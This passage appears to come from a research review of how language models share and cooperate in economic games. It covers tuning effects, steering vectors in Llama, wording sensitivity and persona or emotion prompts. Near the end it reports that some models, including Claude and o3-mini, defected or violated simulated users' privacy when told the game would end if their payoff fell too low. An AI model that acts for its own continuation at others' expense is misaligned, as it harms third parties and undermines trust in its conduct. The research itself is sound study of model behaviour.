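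A single decision with no history avoids this problem. In one-shot public-goods games, the last-stage models contributed 8.6 points more than the instruction-tuned ones, but they were 1.7 points less cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma where players pay to benefit others and 3.9 points less cooperative in the trust game. These differences varied a lot between model families.

Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that training has made models too polite is therefore still unconfirmed. Zephyr's contributions rose from 54% to 89% with preference tuning, which fits the suspicion well, but the results for SmolLM2 and Tülu 3 do not. A public-goods game is also an indirect test of excessive generosity. A better test would compare how much the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model give in a dictator game.

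### How tuning could amplify what the text taught

Text and tuning need not be rivals. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point to a standard result about preference tuning with reinforcement learning. The ideal outcome of such training is a reweighted version of the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / k),

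where k sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model splits the money evenly in 40% of its answers and keeps everything in 60%. If raters' preferences give the even split a reward that is higher by 1, and k is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Its probability goes from 40% to 83%.

In this example, the model learns the even split in pretraining, and preference tuning turns it from one common answer into the usual one. This could also help explain why a tuned model gives such similar answers when researchers repeat a question. But if raters preferred shrewd answers, the same formula would make those more common instead, so we can't use it to tell whether real preference tuning makes models more generous.

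### Do base models behave more like people?

If models get their social preferences from human text, base models should be good at predicting what people do. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of base and tuned models, using more than 10,000 decisions people made in multi-round games. They measured the probability each model assigned to choices such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The base model predicted people's choices better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 comparisons.

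In one-shot games, the tuned model was better in 57 of 71 pairs. The same reversal occurred in a bargaining game. Tuned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, and base models won 82 to 4 in later rounds. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves models towards behaviour that people approve of or theory prescribes, and away from the retaliation and bargaining habits that develop over several rounds. They also note that one-shot games are common in training text, so tuning may have reinforced textbook answers.

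This doesn't show that tuned models predict more kindness, because in one-shot games their predictions were closer than those of base models to the game-theoretic equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that predicts generosity well also may not be generous itself.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar gap in data from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both made models worse at predicting individual responses. The average effects were small (0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, respectively), but the gap from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. However, a model tuned on human responses predicted people better than its base model did, even in tasks it had not seen.

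These experiments suggest that any human-like pattern in a tuned model's choices is more likely to come from pretraining than from tuning. But they cover psychology in general, so they can't show whether tuned models share more than people do.

### Has the model memorised the game?

Chan and colleagues used newly written stories, so their models could not have memorised the exact questions. But a model may recognise a dictator game in a new story and give the usual answer. Changing the incentives is a harder test. Bin Tareaf did this in the ultimatum game by giving responders 40 points for a rejection, and only one of his twelve models correctly adjusted its acceptance threshold.

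The dictator game allows a similar test. Suppose the recipient gets $4 for every dollar the dictator gives. A dictator with $100 who wants equal payoffs should give only $20, which leaves both players with $80. The Fehr-Schmidt utility predicts this gift for any β above 0.2, since each dollar given costs the dictator $1 and closes the gap by $5. A dictator who wants the largest total should give all $100. A model that still gives $50 is probably repeating the familiar answer or following a rule to halve whatever it has.

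The predictions change again if each dollar given is worth only 25 cents to the recipient. Equal payoffs require a gift of $80, which a dictator will make only if β is above 0.8, and the total payoff is largest when the dictator gives nothing. A memorised answer, a taste for equality and a concern for the total all lead to different gifts, whereas the first two lead to the same gift in the ordinary game.

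### Training on maths

DeepSeekMath allows a cleaner test than most earlier comparisons of whether reasoning training leads to free-riding, because the same model is available before and after reinforcement learning on maths. In Liu and colleagues' public-goods game, its contributions fell from 36% before this training to 4% after it. In a game about a shared resource, the share of restrained choices fell from 59% to 22%. The training reward had no term for selfishness, so training in a purely technical skill seems to have changed how the model treats others.

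It is only one small model, though, and we don't know whether it would keep its unit in a single round or only in response to its copies keeping theirs. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages, and a later stage of reinforcement learning for instruction following made it more cooperative.

### Generosity inside Llama

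All this evidence comes from models' choices. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the internal activity that produces a generous choice. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base model as Tülu 3.

The researchers first asked the model to divide $100 and to answer with only the number of dollars it would give away. They calculated an average gift from the probabilities of the ten most likely next words or numbers. The average was 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called the model "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% when it said "selfish" instead. By default, then, the model gave nearly as much as it did when the prompt called it generous.

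The next step was to find how the model's internal activity differs between the two persona prompts. At each of the model's 32 layers, this activity is a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

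For each layer, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous one. They then scored every feature by how far this difference pointed in its direction:

score of a feature = (generous activity − selfish activity) · feature direction.

To avoid features that depend on one wording, they repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the amount of money, the adjectives or the description of the task. They kept only features that scored highly and pointed the same way in all nine pairs. Their candidates were the top 2,048 of more than eight million features, and most were in the middle layers.

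Zhang and colleagues also recorded when these features were active in other tasks. Of these features, 328 were relatively more active on maths, logic and multi-step questions, and they link these to deliberation. Another 327 were more active on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 1,393 fell in between or were rarely active.

### Swapping and steering

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the generous prompt with selected features set to their values from the selfish prompt. Changing the features linked to deliberation lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.0 point for the features linked to quick judgements and 0.6 points for a random set of unclassified features.

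The two persona prompts produce gifts 27 points apart, so the deliberation-linked features alone account for more than a third of the difference. The reverse swap, from the generous prompt into the selfish one, increased giving. These features therefore seem to transmit either choice, selfish or generous, rather than specifically promoting generosity.

A swap requires a matching prompt to copy from. To change the model's choices without one, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector, a direction that they could add to the model's activity in each layer:

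f = Σ (feature's value under "generous" − its value under "selfish") · feature direction,

new activity = old activity + c · f.

The number c sets the strength. With a neutral prompt, positive values of c moved the gift towards an even split and negative values moved it towards zero.

The vector also worked in games that weren't used to construct it. As an investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with c = 1 and 2.8% with c = −1. Positive steering also raised public-goods contributions and ultimatum offers. The model thus appears to use some of the same internal features in several games, which would be surprising if it had memorised a separate answer for each.

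### What does the vector represent?

In all of these prompts, the more generous or fairer answer is also a larger number, so a vector that only pushed numbers up would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test with three puzzles that also require a number but involve no sharing. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model must give the price of the ball. Steering had a negligible effect on the answers.

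This rules out a general push towards larger numbers, but not a narrower one. The correct answers to the puzzles are 1, 5 and 7, so a vector that makes "50" more likely than "0" could change every gift without changing these answers. One of the features does make the model more likely to write "split" and "50", and another makes it more likely to write "zero" and "0". A simple check would be to ask the model how much it wants to keep, so that a more generous answer is a smaller number.

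The features linked to deliberation may have a similar explanation. Maths questions and dictator games both require the model to settle on a number, which might be enough to activate the same features. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest a parallel with people who need self-control to override a selfish impulse, though they stress that their labels don't show human-like thinking.

In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept as a responder. A kinder responder has no reason to demand more for itself, and in the Fehr-Schmidt utility only the envy weight α raises this minimum. The vector may therefore represent a norm of equal division more than concern for the other player. This would also explain why positive steering moves dictator gifts towards half.

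The study covers only one small model. The features come from prompts with words like "generous" and "selfish", so they may partly reflect how the model plays an assigned role. Steering under a neutral prompt shows that these features can change the default gift of 46.4%, but not that they normally produce it. To test that, researchers would have to switch the features off under the neutral prompt and see whether the gift falls.

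The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training created the features, because it examined only the tuned model. Repeating it on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would help. If the same vector changed how much the base model gave, the features would probably have come from pretraining, and tuning would at most have made the generous answer more common.

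## Do a language model's choices reflect a stable preference?

Calling a model's generosity a preference implies that the model's choices are consistent across situations. Researchers can test this by rewording a question without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer changes. They can also look for one set of weights that fits the model's choices in several games, or measure a preference in one task and use it to predict what the model does in another.

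People would not do perfectly on all of these tests. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same participants play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Inequality aversion predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but individuals' behaviour less well. It seemed to capture different motives in different games, and they found that these motives correlated only weakly within the same person. A language model could therefore be as consistent as a typical participant without being perfectly consistent.

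### The same question in other words

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator question and put each one to eight models ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt one at a time, with eight variants of each. The units included currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message, and the variants ranged from no prompt to the long ones that companies write for their own chatbots.

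Most of the models usually split the endowment evenly. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 rarely departed from an even split, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous.

Some of these changes could reasonably affect a choice. Someone might well share water more evenly than dollars, and a long system prompt can contain values. DeepSeek's system prompt made several companies' models more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect. But "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing, so Gemini clearly fails to show a stable preference there.

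For most of the other models, the size of the wording effect is harder to judge. The published plots pool the ten wordings with the ten repetitions, so they mix the effect of wording with random variation. Each model also wrote a free answer and then extracted the amounts from it, so extraction errors could make its choices look inconsistent. The paper also describes DeepSeek in contradictory ways, listing it both among the models that became more generous under DeepSeek's system prompt and among those that barely changed in any setting.

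Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They used the Slider Measure, a psychological test of social value orientation with six questions. Each question offers nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person, and the score is an angle:

angle = arctan((average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)).

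A player who always takes the most points for herself, and breaks ties in the other player's favor, scores about 8°. A player who always picks the most equal option scores about 37°.

Reversing the order of the nine options lowered the models' scores on average, even though the options themselves were the same. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower, while GPT-5.4 scored higher. GPT-5.4 also went from a self-interested score to a prosocial one when the researchers asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. However, predicting a choice is a different task from making one, and most models' scores changed little when they were asked to predict.

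All the average scores fell between the most common human scores, 8° and 37°, but that range runs from near-complete selfishness to strict equality, so scores within it can reflect very different preferences. However, Saponara and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the scores from the probabilities of the first word or number in the answer. The order of the options might affect a model less if it works through them before choosing.

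A model can also pass the rewording test without having a preference. If Claude 3 Haiku's even split is only a stock reply to questions about sharing, it would still split evenly when the question is reworded.

### One pair of weights for several games

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both Fehr-Schmidt weights, envy (α) and guilt (β), for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. Gemma played both roles in the ultimatum game, with between 2 and 10 units to divide, whole-number offers and 100 repetitions per setting. They estimated α ≈ 0.454 from the lowest offer that Gemma accepted more than half the time, and β ≈ 0.542 from its average offer. For people, they cite an α of 0.6 to 1.0 and a β of 0.2 to 0.3, so Gemma weighted guilt above envy, the reverse of the usual human order.

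The envy estimate doesn't match Gemma's behaviour. By the formula for rejections, a responder with α = 0.454 turns down anything below

0.454 / (1 + 2 × 0.454) ≈ 24%.

Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepts any positive offer, but their estimate of its α implies that it would refuse offers of 1 or 2 units out of 10. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125, less than a third of their estimate.

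Small pools may explain the discrepancy. If there are only 3 units to divide, the smallest positive offer is a third of the total, and a responder who accepts it could have an α as high as 1. If there are 2 units, the smallest positive offer is an even split, which everyone accepts. Averaging these upper limits across pools would give a figure well above the limit from the largest pool.

Gemma's offers don't establish the guilt estimate, β. When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players names and genders, its average offers were between 46% and 48%, which could reflect either guilt or fear of rejection. Even if guilt is the reason, an offer of half shows only that β is above 0.5, which is consistent with both 0.54 and 0.7.

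The reversed order may still be right. If Gemma's β is above 0.5, a corrected α of at most 0.125 would make the reversal larger. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar combination for a GPT model. The model gave more than people do in the dictator game, and as a responder it accepted $1 in all 100 runs, which implies an envy weight close to zero.

Both of Gemma's weights come from a single game, however, so they don't yet show that one pair of weights fits its choices in several games. They do imply testable predictions. With β = 0.542, Gemma should split evenly as a dictator but contribute nothing in the seven-player public-goods game described earlier, where full contribution requires a β of at least 0.77. If Gemma gave half in both games, its behaviour would look more consistent but would contradict the estimates.

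The steering experiment on Llama is some evidence that the model's choices in different games have a common basis. Zhang and colleagues found that their vector also increased giving in dictator games where each dollar given was worth $4 or 25 cents to the recipient. But a vector can shift choices in the same direction in every game even if no single pair of α and β values fits them all.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

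Preferences are also harder to infer in games with several rounds, because a player who contributes little may be selfish or may have failed to think ahead. If we assume that players plan perfectly, we will count a failure to think ahead as selfishness. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences and mistakes together, using its Preference-Behavior Model.

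The preference part is a utility function. If the language model ends up with X, its partner with Y, and the environment with a benefit or harm E, the utility is

U = [M · ((1 − A) · X + A · Y) − Q · |X − Y| + V · E] / 10, with M + |Q| + V = 1.

M is the weight on money, and A is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. At A = 0 the agent counts only its own earnings, and at A = 0.5 it counts both players' earnings equally. Q is the weight on the gap between the two players' earnings, and a negative Q means the agent prefers inequality. V is the weight on the environment. The 10 is the number of tokens a player receives each round, and dividing by it only sets the units.

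With V at zero, the formula becomes the Fehr-Schmidt utility with

β = Q/M + A and α = Q/M − A.

Caring about the partner's money thus raises the guilt weight, β, and lowers the envy weight, α, by the same amount. Since A is never negative, α can't exceed β. The formula therefore can't represent the usual human order, in which α is larger than β, so its estimates can't show whether language models reverse it.

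The behavioural part allows for several kinds of imperfection. An agent may give less weight to later rounds, and in some decisions it may consider only the current one. It may tend to repeat its previous action. It may choose an action that is slightly worse than the best one, with a probability that falls as the difference in value grows:

probability of an action ∝ exp(precision × value of the action).

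Suppose there are two actions, one worth a single token more than the other, and the precision is 20. One token is 0.1 in the units of U, so the odds are e² to 1 and the agent picks the better action 88% of the time. Finally, the agent may occasionally choose at random. With lapses, the probability of choosing an action becomes

(1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_far + ω · p_near] + ε / (number of actions),

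where ε is the share of random choices and ω is the share of the remaining choices that look only one round ahead. p_far and p_near are the probabilities of the action with and without planning for later rounds.

Abels and colleagues then search for the values of all these quantities that make the observed choices most probable. Their starting assumptions favour careful planning, so an estimate includes mistakes only if the data support them.

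### Three dilemmas and fifteen tests

The experiment used three recent open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B from Meta, and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played one to five rounds with a scripted partner. The prompt stated the partner's rule, such as copying the model's previous move. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

In the public-goods game, a contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse, and each player's return fell as total effort rose. Choices in all three games also affected the environment. The prompt stated this effect in numbers, but it never changed anyone's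 earnings.

For each game, Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios with different returns, partners and starting inequality. In some, the motives conflicted. For instance, contributing in the public-goods game could help the partner but harm the environment. The models played 100 scenarios ten times each and the other 400 once. The repetitions helped show how much of a model's behaviour was random.

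The models also took fifteen elicitation tests, in which they chose from fixed menus. Ten are established tests for people, including the Slider Measure, and five are new. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it weighs tokens for itself against a donation to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers, so the results can be compared directly with those from the games.

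Without a persona prompt, the estimates from the elicitation tests differ sharply from those from the games. In the tests, all three models had an A of about one half, so they valued a token for the other person about as much as one for themselves. A was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was also high in the tests and mostly much lower in the games. The weight on inequality was near zero in both.

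Language models often choose even splits as dictators, but this is very weak evidence of inequity aversion and is consistent with a near-zero inequality weight. An agent with A = 0.5 has no preference among the ways of dividing a fixed sum, since one player loses exactly what the other gains, so even a slight dislike of inequality makes it choose an even split. In Fehr-Schmidt terms, with that slight dislike, the agent's β is just above 0.5, but its α is close to −0.5, so it welcomes the other player's gains even when it is behind.

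Poor planning can't explain the whole gap between the tests and the games. Abels and colleagues used the elicited weights to predict choices in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than these weights predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they kept a lot and left their partners with little.

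The partner may be part of the explanation. The elicitation tests involve a passive recipient, while the partner in a game follows a rule that the model is told in advance. In other experiments, models have changed their offers depending on whether they faced a person or a machine, and they may be less generous to a player that follows a script. Researchers could test this by describing the recipient the same way in both kinds of task.

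### Do measured preferences predict anything?

Researchers often estimate a model's social-preference weights from menu choices alone, as Cook and colleagues did with dictator-style allocations in 2026. These estimates may not predict how a model plays against someone. Saponara and colleagues found no connection between eight models' scores on the Slider Measure and their play in the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take three quarters of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which lets the pot grow. Both gain if they keep passing, but if one passes and the other ends the game on the next turn, the player who passed gets between a third and three fifths less than she could have taken. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn therefore ends the game immediately.

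Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate connection. The models' play was steadier than their scores. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn when the game could end in an even split, and GPT-5.4 ended the game from the third turn on, whatever the prompt. Most models also played much the same way whether the last pass led to an even split or to nothing for anyone. People cooperated more when a fair ending was possible, so the models' stability partly reflects a failure to respond to the payoffs. Three of the eight models also failed most attempts at a comprehension test.

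However, when Saponara and colleagues gave the models a real participant's six answers and told them to act accordingly, they passed more when the answers were more prosocial. So the models connect the two tasks if the prompt contains a profile, although their own scores are a poor guide to how they play.

The preferences that a study measures also depend on whether models can give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, weak preferences dropped out, and the remaining ones matched forced choices in the scenarios much better. When the models could also answer neutrally in the scenarios, many kept selecting "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to zero or below. Abels and colleagues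 always required a choice from their menus, so some of the concern for others that they measured may have been weak.

Estimates from games carried over to other games better than estimates from menus did. To test this, Abels and colleagues wrote persona prompts for 24 preference profiles, which combine different priorities about money for oneself or others, equality or inequality, and the environment. For example, one persona wants to improve its own outcome and widen the gap between itself and others, and another cares only about the environment. One profile has no priorities, so 23 have a definite target. The table compares some of these targets with the average estimates.

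| Weight and its target | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight (A), 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the money weight (A), 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (Q), 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Inequality (Q), −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money (M), 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (M), 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (M), 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The models followed extreme instructions closely but did not distinguish clearly between intermediate ones. Personas with money weights of one third and one half behaved, on average, almost as if they had the same weight. The estimated weights also varied by game. Personas that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

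Abels and colleagues then fitted the whole model, including the part that describes mistakes, to one game and used it without adjustment to predict choices in another. They compared its predictions with those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended weights and assumed almost perfect play. In most cases, the transferred model predicted the actual choice at least as often as the benchmark did. It was better in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and worse in a few others, such as the transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public-goods game for Muse. It was less consistent at predicting how much each player would end up with.

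This is good evidence that the method measures something real, but weaker evidence that language models have stable preferences of their own. The transfer results come from models given the same persona prompt in both games. A model told to care only about others will tend to do so in each, which could explain much of the agreement between games. The transferred model did have to recover the priorities from behaviour, without seeing the prompt. The evidence about the language models' default preferences is weaker. A and Q stayed near zero in all three games, but the environmental weight varied. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game and persona, so a change like the one from "Bitcoin" to "BTC" could shift the estimates.

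### Known objectives and inferred ones

The designers of an inequity-averse learner know its envy weight (α) and guilt weight (β), but they don't know in advance what it will learn to do. The same penalty can lead agents to clean in one game and bring no improvement in another, and an envy weight that works in one game may be sixty times too large for the next. Designers therefore have to train the agent in each new environment and observe how it behaves.

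Researchers can easily observe a language model's behaviour directly, but they have to infer its objective, and that inference depends on what they assume about its mistakes. A model that keeps all its tokens may be selfish and good at the game, or it may be generous but wrong about who benefits from a contribution. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to settle what an imperfect agent wants. Abels and colleagues likewise acknowledge that when preferences and mistakes are fitted together, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

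Knowing an agent's objective helps most when something goes wrong. Mohamed and colleagues could compare their agents' estimates with the true rewards when inequity-averse learners with a look-ahead stopped harvesting, and they traced the likely cause to the look-ahead. Researchers have no fairness term to inspect when Gemini gives more of a currency labelled "BTC" than of one labelled "Bitcoin". They can map such effects by testing many more wordings, but each result covers only the wordings and games they have tried.

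## How easily can each kind of preference be altered or exploited?

An agent's operator, the person or company that deploys it, may want to change how much the agent cares about others. Another player may prefer to leave the agent as it is and profit from its generosity. An agent can be easy to alter but hard to exploit, or the reverse. For example, a language model may turn selfish when given a one-sentence instruction, yet still refuse to pay for a free-rider. A learner with an engineered social reward may be unable to read instructions at all, but keep cleaning a shared river while a free-rider benefits.

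### Telling the model who it is

The easiest way to alter a language model's play is a persona prompt, which tells it what kind of person to be. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) wrote twelve such prompts for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in several versions during 2023. Three of the personas were altruistic (one was a "selfless philanthropist"), three cooperative, three selfish and three competitive. Three more prompts served as controls. One called the model a helpful assistant, one called it a participant in a psychology experiment, and one was blank.

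None of the personas mentioned payoffs, so the model had to work out what a philanthropist or a ruthless trader would do in the game. The instructions for both games also stated that the goal was to earn money, which conflicted with the altruistic personas. The table shows averages over three versions of the model.

| Persona | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in a six-round prisoner's dilemma |
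|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, the model could give any of five amounts, but it usually gave either nothing or half the money. If these had been its only two choices, it would have given half in 88% of games with an altruistic persona, 36% with a control prompt and 10% with a selfish persona. The personas therefore seem to change how often the model gives half more than they change the size of a typical gift.

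How much a persona can change a model's giving depends on how much the model gives by default. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly half by default, and calling it selfish changed its gifts far more than calling it generous did. For such a model, changing one word of the persona can reduce giving much more than it can increase it.

Personas that describe a person without naming a motive have less predictable effects. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, gave ten models random identities, each with an age, sex, education level, income, occupation and one of 16 personality types. Each model played 10,000 dictator games. The recipient was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, and in some games the dictator could also take money.

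Ma then estimated how each of 14 factors affected the share given. Human studies suggest a direction for 12 of these effects. Llama 3.1 405B matched that direction for ten of the 12, and GPT-4o for only two. GPT-4o gave more when it would meet the recipient afterwards and less when it could also take money, but no part of its assigned identity had a significant effect on how much it gave. With more than 9,500 usable games, the study would probably have detected a large effect.

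The results for the smallest models are less informative. Ma excluded every game in which a model had miscalculated the payoffs, which left only 5% of the games for Qwen2.5 7B.

GPT-4o's gifts don't depend on the sex or occupation of the persona in its prompt. Ma counts this as a failure to behave like a human, and suggests that training against stereotypes may have caused it. It is a limitation for an operator who wants the model to play a particular person, but may be useful to one who wants it to treat recipients consistently.

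### Instructions that miss their target

When a prompt fails to produce the behaviour it specifies, the operator lacks control over the model. Being too easy for outsiders to change is a separate problem, though the same model can have both.

The selfish personas of Phelps and Russell look like a failure of control because they cooperated 41% of the time. But selfish players sometimes have good reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Each player earned $5 per round if both cooperated and $3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $7 and the other player nothing. One of the partners began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. Against this partner, a selfish player who cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last earns

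5 × 5 + 7 = 32 dollars,

compared with 7 + 5 × 3 = 22 for defecting throughout.

Another partner always defected. Cooperating with it costs $3 a round and never pays off, so a strategic player should soon stop. In the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5, the selfish personas cooperated less with this partner than with one that always cooperated. In the November 2023 version, the choice of partner had little effect on how much they cooperated, which suggests that their remaining cooperation was not a sensible plan to earn more.

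The altruistic personas also worked only partly. As dictators, they did not give significantly more than the cooperative ones, so the model responded to the general direction of the prompt but barely to its strength. The much newer models studied by Abels and colleagues had the same problem. An operator therefore can't rely on instructing an agent to value its partner's money half as much as its own.

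### Induced emotions

A prompt that doesn't mention generosity or selfishness can also change how a model shares money. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, using either a steering vector or a prompt that asked the model to simulate a feeling.

When the researchers induced sadness or disgust in the model, it rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Sadness also made it give more in the dictator game. Earlier experiments with people had found similar effects. More rejections imply a higher envy weight α, and larger gifts imply a higher guilt weight β, so sadness appears to raise both. A stronger preference for equal division could also explain the pattern, as it could for Zhang and colleagues' vector.

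The prompts often had extreme effects, while the steering vectors' effects were more gradual and closer to the human pattern, but also smaller and less reliable. When the model had to choose between a sure payment and a gamble, even a prompt for mild fear made it refuse every gamble. The steering vector for fear made it more cautious, but the model's choices still depended on how much it could win.

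Neither emotion prompts nor emotion vectors reproduced the human pattern when the model allocated help to welfare recipients. In earlier experiments, angry people gave recipients less and sad people gave them more. The prompts had no consistent effect on the model, while the sadness and anger vectors both made it give more, so an operator who used the anger vector to make the model stricter would have made it more generous.

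Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering made the model's choices more consistent but amplified the effects of induced emotions. On many tasks, steering a model that did not reason first changed little besides its tone. An operator who turns on reasoning to get more consistent decisions may therefore also make the model easier to influence.

Cook and colleagues shifted inequality aversion more directly, both by framing and with control vectors, another form of steering vector. The shifts were less reliable in complex tasks.

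### A moral story around the same choice

An operator can also leave the agent's character alone and change the description of the situation. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, did this in MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games for two players. They compared neutral versions of both games with three moral stories:

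- Two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and share them.
- Two AI companies can respect their users' privacy or violate it to gain an advantage.
- Two makers of a household cleaner can pay for a production process that doesn't harm the environment, or avoid the cost.

Nine models played against an opponent that either always cooperated or always defected. The prompts set no goal, as in the earlier experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The first two columns of figures below show average cooperation over both games, both opponents and all conditions. The last two cover public-goods games against an opponent that never contributed.

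| Model | Neutral, all games | Moral story, all games | Neutral, against a non-contributor | Contract, against a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 8% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 7% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 3% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 4% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 2% | 12% |
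| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% | 0% | 17% |

The moral stories raised every model's average cooperation. But Qwen3 still defected in more than 90% of cases, so a moral description changes some models far more than others.

Most models cooperated most under the contract and least when users' privacy was at stake. This is morally odd, since lying about earnings hurts only the partner, while privacy violations hurt people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models cooperate more with a business partner than with a competitor. The Fehr-Schmidt utility counts only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out any harm to the users.

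The wording of the choices may matter as much as the story. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the contract, the prompt listed misreporting as one of two options. Against a partner who always misreported, GPT-4o told the truth 7% of the time, Claude 10% and o3-mini 2%. In the public-goods version, the models had to state an amount. Against a partner who never contributed, they reported between 90% and 100% of their earnings.

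Backmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the generally lower cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The first is that listing the dishonest option may make it seem acceptable, and the second is that the game doesn't allow partial cooperation. The second can't account for models that reported everything. If the first is correct, an operator could make a model much less honest just by listing dishonesty as an option.

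A threat to the agent's survival also changed some choices drastically. In half of the conditions, the simulation ended if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold, and the prompt gave a reason such as bankruptcy. Claude always respected privacy in the prisoner's dilemma when its rival did too, but under this threat it did so only 2% of the time. In the public-goods version of the privacy story, o3-mini went from contributing everything to contributing nothing. But Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 still contributed everything in the public-goods version of the contract when their partner was honest.

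These averages come from only five runs per condition, and some results showed the opposite pattern. In the environmental public-goods game, Claude contributed more to a non-contributor when its survival was at risk (61%) than when it was not (36%).

When Backmann and colleagues rephrased two of the prompts three times each, cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But in three of the four combinations of model and prompt, the original rate was already close to 0% or 100%, which left little room to move in one direction. The result doesn't rule out larger wording effects where a model cooperates only some of the time.

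### Playing against someone who never cooperates

The table also shows that Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o are conditional cooperators, so an opponent that never contributes gains little from them. In the neutral public-goods game without survival risk, Claude contributed 91% when playing with a full contributor and 7% with a non-contributor. Gemini's contributions fell from 60% to 4%, and GPT-4o's from 61% to 8%.

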